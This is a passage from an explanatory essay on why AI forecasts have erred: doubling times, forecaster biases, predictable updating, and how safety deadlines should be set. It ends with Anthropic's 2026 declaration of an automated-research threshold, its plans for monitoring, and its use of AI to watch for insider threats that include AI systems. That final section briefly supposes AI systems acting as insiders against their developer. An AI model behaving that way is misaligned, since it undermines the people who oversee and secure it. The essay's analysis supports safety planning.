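| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
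|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 3.3 times | 10.8 times |
| Halfway between the two trends | 5.1 times | 26 times |
| Four months | 8 times | 64 times |

If the faster trend continues, the compromise forecast is about 36% too low after one year and 59% too low after two. Expecting a slowdown can explain why forecasters underestimated revenue, even though revenue has nothing to do with checkable answers or abundant text. That expectation is generally sensible, since unusually fast growth often slows, but not everyone shared it. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected AI to speed up its own development, and their scenario predicted faster progress than occurred.

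### Different speeds, similar guesses

Forecasters can also produce a cluster without a bias about any kind of task, just by giving similar waits to tasks that progress at different speeds. METR found that the length of task AI could handle doubled about every three months in contest mathematics and every 20 months in Tesla's self-driving. The estimates are noisy, and METR used a different method for driving. With a steady doubling time of d, the wait for any target is:

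wait = d × log₂(target ÷ current level)

A target about 1,000 times beyond the current level needs ten doublings, which would take 2.5 years in contest mathematics and 16.7 years in self-driving. A forecaster who assumed METR's seven-month average doubling time for both would predict 5.8 years for each. Contest mathematics would then reach the target 3.3 years earlier than predicted, and self-driving 10.8 years later.

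Surveyed researchers often answered exactly five or ten years, which suggests that they predict similar waits for very different tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a related habit, called moving-horizon bias, of predicting that human-level AI is 15 to 25 years away regardless of when the forecast is made. The evidence for this bias comes from a small dataset.

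Forecasters could easily mistake a slow start for slow progress. In March 2025, the tasks that AI could handle by clicking around a computer screen were about 50 times shorter than those it could handle in mathematics or software, but their length was growing at a similar rate. METR estimated that computer use was only about two years behind, but it had too few examples of areas with such short tasks to say whether others would catch up in the same way.

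The idea that forecasters expected similar speeds across tasks explains the laundry and language errors better than the mathematics ones. In 2016 researchers expected publishable theorems to take AI far longer than laundry, so they expected different speeds but had the order wrong. Judging difficulty by how much effort a task takes people explains that mistake well. Differences in feedback and data help explain why AI then progressed quickly in mathematics and slowly in robotics, and misread trends explain why even people who expected rapid progress in mathematics underestimated it.

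Forecasts of AI progress in legal argument would help separate the feedback and data explanations, because lawyers have written an enormous amount but no program can reliably mark their arguments. AI as Normal Technology suggests that this lack of automatic checks may hold back legal reasoning, whereas the data explanation makes it more likely that progress will come earlier than experts forecast. A newly invented video game would test the reverse case, because it would have a clear score but almost no text about how to play it, as long as some lab had a reason to try.

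## What the pattern implies for safety timelines

AI's early surprises seem to have an obvious practical lesson. If experts keep expecting slower progress than occurs, safety measures should be ready sooner than expert forecasts suggest. A safety timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach an ability that particular safety measures must be ready for, and the argument for shortening one has four steps:

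1. Experts have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.
2. They did so because of a bias and not just bad luck.
3. Forecasters still have that bias.
4. The bias affects forecasts of the abilities that safety measures guard against.

Experts underestimated progress on mathematics and language benchmarks, but not on driverless taxis or laundry. It is harder to tell whether this reflects bias or luck, because one misjudgement about the pace of the whole field can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once.

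It is also unclear whether the bias has persisted after these surprises. Forecasters had adjusted their expectations for olympiad mathematics by early 2026. But that spring, a new model nearly reached LEAP's end-of-year forecast for METR's time horizon before the survey had closed.

Most forecasts underestimated AI's hacking ability, but forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory. The argument is therefore much stronger for safety timelines that depend on hacking than for those that depend on laboratory help for beginners.

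### Updates a forecaster can see coming

Forecasters who expect to move their dates earlier next year should consider moving them now. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Joe Carlsmith, 2023) described people who became much more worried about AI with each impressive new model, even though they had expected models to improve. Carlsmith admitted that he had done the same.

The rule such people break is called conservation of expected evidence. If H is the outcome and E is evidence that may turn up, then:

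P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

A forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. In Carlsmith's example, someone is 80% sure that a future model will be frighteningly capable. They would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their probability today should be 42%.

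Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a certain AI model will be built, and would put the risk at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 42%. They will probably become more worried, which is reasonable, because the 80% chance of rising 8 points is balanced by a 20% chance of falling 32. It would be a mistake to say 10% today because the model still feels remote, then jump to 50% on seeing it.

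Carlsmith had made a similar mistake in an earlier report, which put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together, these estimates imply only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI exists. Carlsmith expected to be more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant when actually faced with such AI, and concluded that 5% was too low.

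People shouldn't always trust their future reactions in this way. Someone afraid of flying knows that a crash will feel more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate of the risk beforehand.

The rule also means that a coherent forecaster can never think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability will grow x-fold. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of automating its own research by 2030 must therefore be at least 80% sure of never reaching 25%. If they expect a couple of impressive models that would take them to 25%, then 5% is too low.

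Forecast dates can drift later without breaking the rule. Suppose a forecaster gives an ability a constant 13% chance of arriving each year, which puts the median arrival date about five years away. If the ability hasn't arrived a year later, the median is still about five years away. Saying "five years" every year is therefore coherent, although it is a poor forecast if people can see the ability getting closer.

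Repeated moves in the unexpected direction are more concerning. Carlsmith argues that people who think an outcome unlikely should generally expect evidence to make it look even less likely, so growing steadily more worried about it is a warning sign. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's superforecasters raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 between summer 2025 and spring 2026, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. On this scale, credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. One such rise doesn't indicate a mistake, but panellists who expect another next year should raise their ratings now.

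### Which date a forecaster reports

A calibrated forecaster can still err mostly in one direction. Waiting times are usually skewed, because an ability can't arrive before today but could take many decades. Suppose a forecaster's median wait is ten years, with about a two-thirds chance that the true wait is between 3.7 and 27 years (a lognormal distribution). The forecaster could report any of three dates:

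| Date reported | Wait | Chance the ability arrives sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 3.7 years | 16% |
| Median | 10 years | 50% |
| Mean | 16.5 years | 69% |

A forecaster who always reported the mean date would see about seven in ten abilities arrive before that date, even without having misjudged anything. A forecaster who reported the most likely date would usually predict abilities sooner than they arrived, which may explain part of *AI 2027*'s shortfall.

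Skew doesn't explain the errors of the researchers surveyed since 2016, because AI Impacts asked them for the date at which the chance reached 50%. A shared cause might explain them. If every milestone depends on the same uncertain pace of progress, even a calibrated forecaster will see most milestones come early when progress is faster than expected and late when it is slower, and we can check the forecasts against only one actual pace. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed to similar behaviour in financial markets, where forecasts of interest rates seem to move predictably, and argued that this can be rational when the thing being forecast has a slowly changing trend.

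### Correcting by kind of task

The simplest way to use past errors is to multiply a new forecast by the old ratio error for the same kind of task:

corrected wait = stated wait × past ratio error

Researchers in 2016 expected AI to take 33.8 years to match the best Putnam entrants. Judging by the 2025 olympiad gold, it took about nine, or 0.27 times the forecast. Laundry folding has already taken 1.9 times as long as forecast. If forecasters now put a new mathematical ability and a new household chore both eight years away, applying these ratios would put the mathematical ability about two years away and the chore at least 15.

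Those figures are uncertain because each depends on a single milestone. Robots also seem to have reached the survey's 5 km running milestone, in about 0.8 times the forecast wait. Averaging that ratio with the one for laundry (using the geometric mean, which suits ratios) gives 1.2, which reduces the estimated wait for the chore from 15 years to ten.

Forecasters also learn. Researchers surveyed in 2022 had already brought the Putnam date forward to 2027, five years away, and AI reached the milestone in three. Multiplying their five years by 0.27 would have given about 1.4 years, turning a forecast two years too late into one more than a year and a half too early. A half-strength correction, using the square root of the ratio, would have given 2.6 years. That is close to three, but one case can't establish how strong the correction should be.

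Correcting every forecast by the same factor looks worse. Multiplying or dividing all the waits forecast in 2016 by 1.5 worsened the survey's score. Levermore found that even a factor of 1.2 worsened it, from 0.19 to 0.21 when the waits were shortened and to 0.25 when they were lengthened. This makes sense if the forecasts were too early for some kinds of task and too late for others. However, Levermore did the scoring in early 2023, before the largest surprises in mathematics, so shorter waits might score better today.

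Short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk. So it gives no reason to trust the people who were right about benchmarks more on catastrophe, though this isn't a very strong test, since many of the questions weren't about AI. A better test will come in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute can score the next questions. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

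### Thresholds that need one ability, and thresholds that need all of them

When AI learns mathematics earlier than experts expected, or laundry later, that changes a safety timeline only if the timeline's threshold depends on those abilities. AI can't replace every human worker until it can do the job that is hardest to automate, so the date of that threshold depends on the ability that arrives last. Slow progress on laundry wouldn't delay the threshold for dangerous hacking, because a model that can break into a power company's computers is dangerous even if it can't do household chores.

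Suppose AI will gain three abilities with median waits of 3, 5 and 12 years, and that each has a constant chance of arriving in any year. If they are independent, then by year t:

chance of at least one = 1 − 2^(−t/3 − t/5 − t/12)

chance of all three = (1 − 2^(−t/3)) × (1 − 2^(−t/5)) × (1 − 2^(−t/12))

Setting each chance to 50% gives the median wait. The table also covers the opposite extreme, in which the abilities always arrive early or late together.

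| Threshold | Median wait if independent | Median wait if they move together |
|---|---|---|
| Any one ability | 1.6 years | 3 years |
| Any two | 5.3 years | 5 years |
| All three | 15.3 years | 12 years |

If the three abilities arrive independently, the median wait for the first is shorter than the median for any one of them, because any of the three could come early. The median wait for all three is longer than any of the individual medians, because a delay in one is enough to hold up the full set.

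Suppose the fastest ability arrives sooner than expected, and its median should have been one year instead of three. The wait for at least one ability halves, from 1.6 years to 0.8, while the wait for all three barely changes, from 15.3 to 14.8. If instead the slowest median should have been 24 years rather than 12, the wait for all three grows to about 25 years, but the wait for the first rises only to 1.7. So slow progress on laundry is no reason to worry less about hacking, and fast progress in mathematics alone does little to bring forward the automation of all work.

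Automated AI research has both kinds of threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's safety policy sets out two ways to reach its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which requires every ability they use. The other is that models start improving twice as fast, substantially because of AI, which could happen while people still do much of the work.

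Confusing faster research with fully automated research can leave a gap in a safety case. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

But a few strong abilities may not be enough to speed up research much. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that work other than coding can become a strict bottleneck, though not all his colleagues there agree with his model. If coding takes half of researchers' time and nothing else gets faster, even instant coding can only double their output. If an AI codes very well but chooses poor experiments, a lab's pace might therefore still be limited by its slowest step.

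### Current forecasts of general AI

LEAP's best-known dates are for a threshold that requires nearly every ability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

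In April and May 2026 the median was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group thought 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20% gives these rough figures for experts:

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

By this estimate, experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2057. They could still expect dangerous hacking ability in 2026, because a system can be excellent at hacking long before it outperforms professionals in every office job.

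Lifland and Kokotajlo expect much faster progress, although their milestone is narrower. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo thought superintelligence would follow about a year later, and Lifland thought it would take about two years.

They first considered simply assuming that progress would continue at 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. The step from automated coding to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A past ratio is a good guide only if the causes of progress stay the same, and they had specific reasons to expect a change.

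Ege Erdil, whose essay on Moravec's paradox put plumbers and surgeons among the last to be automated, argues that benchmarks mislead people about full automation. A benchmark covers the parts of a job that are easy to package and score and leaves out much of what a worker does. METR's time horizon is a good example. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks that are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria a program can check, and few jobs consist entirely of such tasks.

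Erdil's point is a good reason not to predict when AI will replace all workers by extrapolating a benchmark curve. It is less reassuring about hacking, where the real task is much like the test. A program can check whether a break-in worked, and an attacker can try again if it fails.

### How early to be ready

A median date is usually the wrong deadline for a safety measure, because half the time the ability will arrive first. Suppose each year of being ready too early costs c, and each year of being late costs l. The total expected cost is lowest at the date when:

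chance the ability has arrived = c ÷ (c + l)

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the deadline should be the date by which the ability has a 10% chance of arriving. For the ability with a median arrival time of five years, that date is about nine months away. If being late and being early are equally bad, the deadline should be the median date.

The right deadline therefore depends on the downsides of preparing early. Writing an emergency plan wastes little effort even if nobody needs it for ten years. Restricting useful models does much more harm, because it denies people the models' benefits and may push users towards less careful developers. Safeguards that engineers design before they have seen a system may also suit it badly, and false alarms make people less willing to listen to the next warning.

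Acting on an early forecast that fails can do harm. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and stopped training radiologists in 2016, patients would now face a worse shortage. Similarly, the virology test seemed to justify tight limits on AI's help with biology, but beginners in the later laboratory trial did no better with AI than without it. Those limits would still have slowed legitimate researchers.

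*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends setting deadlines according to the type of measure. Governments can wait for visible job losses before changing workforce policy, but safety and security measures should respond to new AI capabilities as they appear. It also suggests agreeing in advance on triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or automating more than half of AI research.

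This allows a less burdensome measure to start on an early date while a more burdensome one waits for a trigger. But the trigger has to be measurable. METR's current tasks are unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours, or about two working days, so they can't show when AI can handle projects of several weeks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

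Forecasts are more useful to planners when they cover one ability at a time. Someone preparing defences against hacking needs the dates by which AI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems, and can't get them from a date for AGI. Separate forecasts also let people correct hacking estimates without applying the same correction to robotics estimates that were wrong in the other direction.

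Researchers can improve those corrections by registering predictions before each test. Developers are well placed to do this because they can predict some results before a model is finished. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after its initial training.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using loss, along with other measurements, to set limits in advance. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes later, which did much to improve AI at mathematics. A limit on loss alone could therefore miss the abilities that have surprised people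 most.

### Acting on expected progress

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had reached a safety threshold because of what it expected from future models. The decision followed an outside investigation of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

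The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI has often beaten forecasts anyway. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

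Doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
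2. Better methods require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the effect of labour follows its square root, so labour must become four to nine times as productive.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain, which fits, although METR's programming trial found that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the acceleration keeps feeding on itself. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop this over the next year, but Kwa's argument suggests where one might appear.

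Several forecasters had expected far less. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Careful forecasters can give an outcome a low probability and be right to change their forecast a lot when it happens, so Mowshowitz goes too far in arguing that anyone who changed their mind a lot after METR's assessment must have made a mistake beforehand. But six weeks before that assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times, so forecasters could have made part of the change then.

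Anthropic had also been slow to recognise acceleration. Its August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the risk report, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

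That autumn, Anthropic revised its filing to investors twice in 15 days. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

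Anthropic could do this because its policy applies when the company does "observe or expect" a doubling. A rule that required an observed doubling would have taken effect too late, because faster research shows up in benchmark trends only after it has produced better models. By the logic of predictable updating, if Anthropic expects next year's models to cross the threshold, it has reason to strengthen security and monitoring this year.

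Anthropic's planned response includes recording critical development work and using AI to look for insider threats from both people and AI systems. The company recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Zinner quotes it as saying "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

A decision based on a forecast is also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR has seen some of the company's forecasts for future models but could not publish them. If Anthropic let METR release them once the models are out, anyone could score the forecasts, and competitors wouldn't get an early look.
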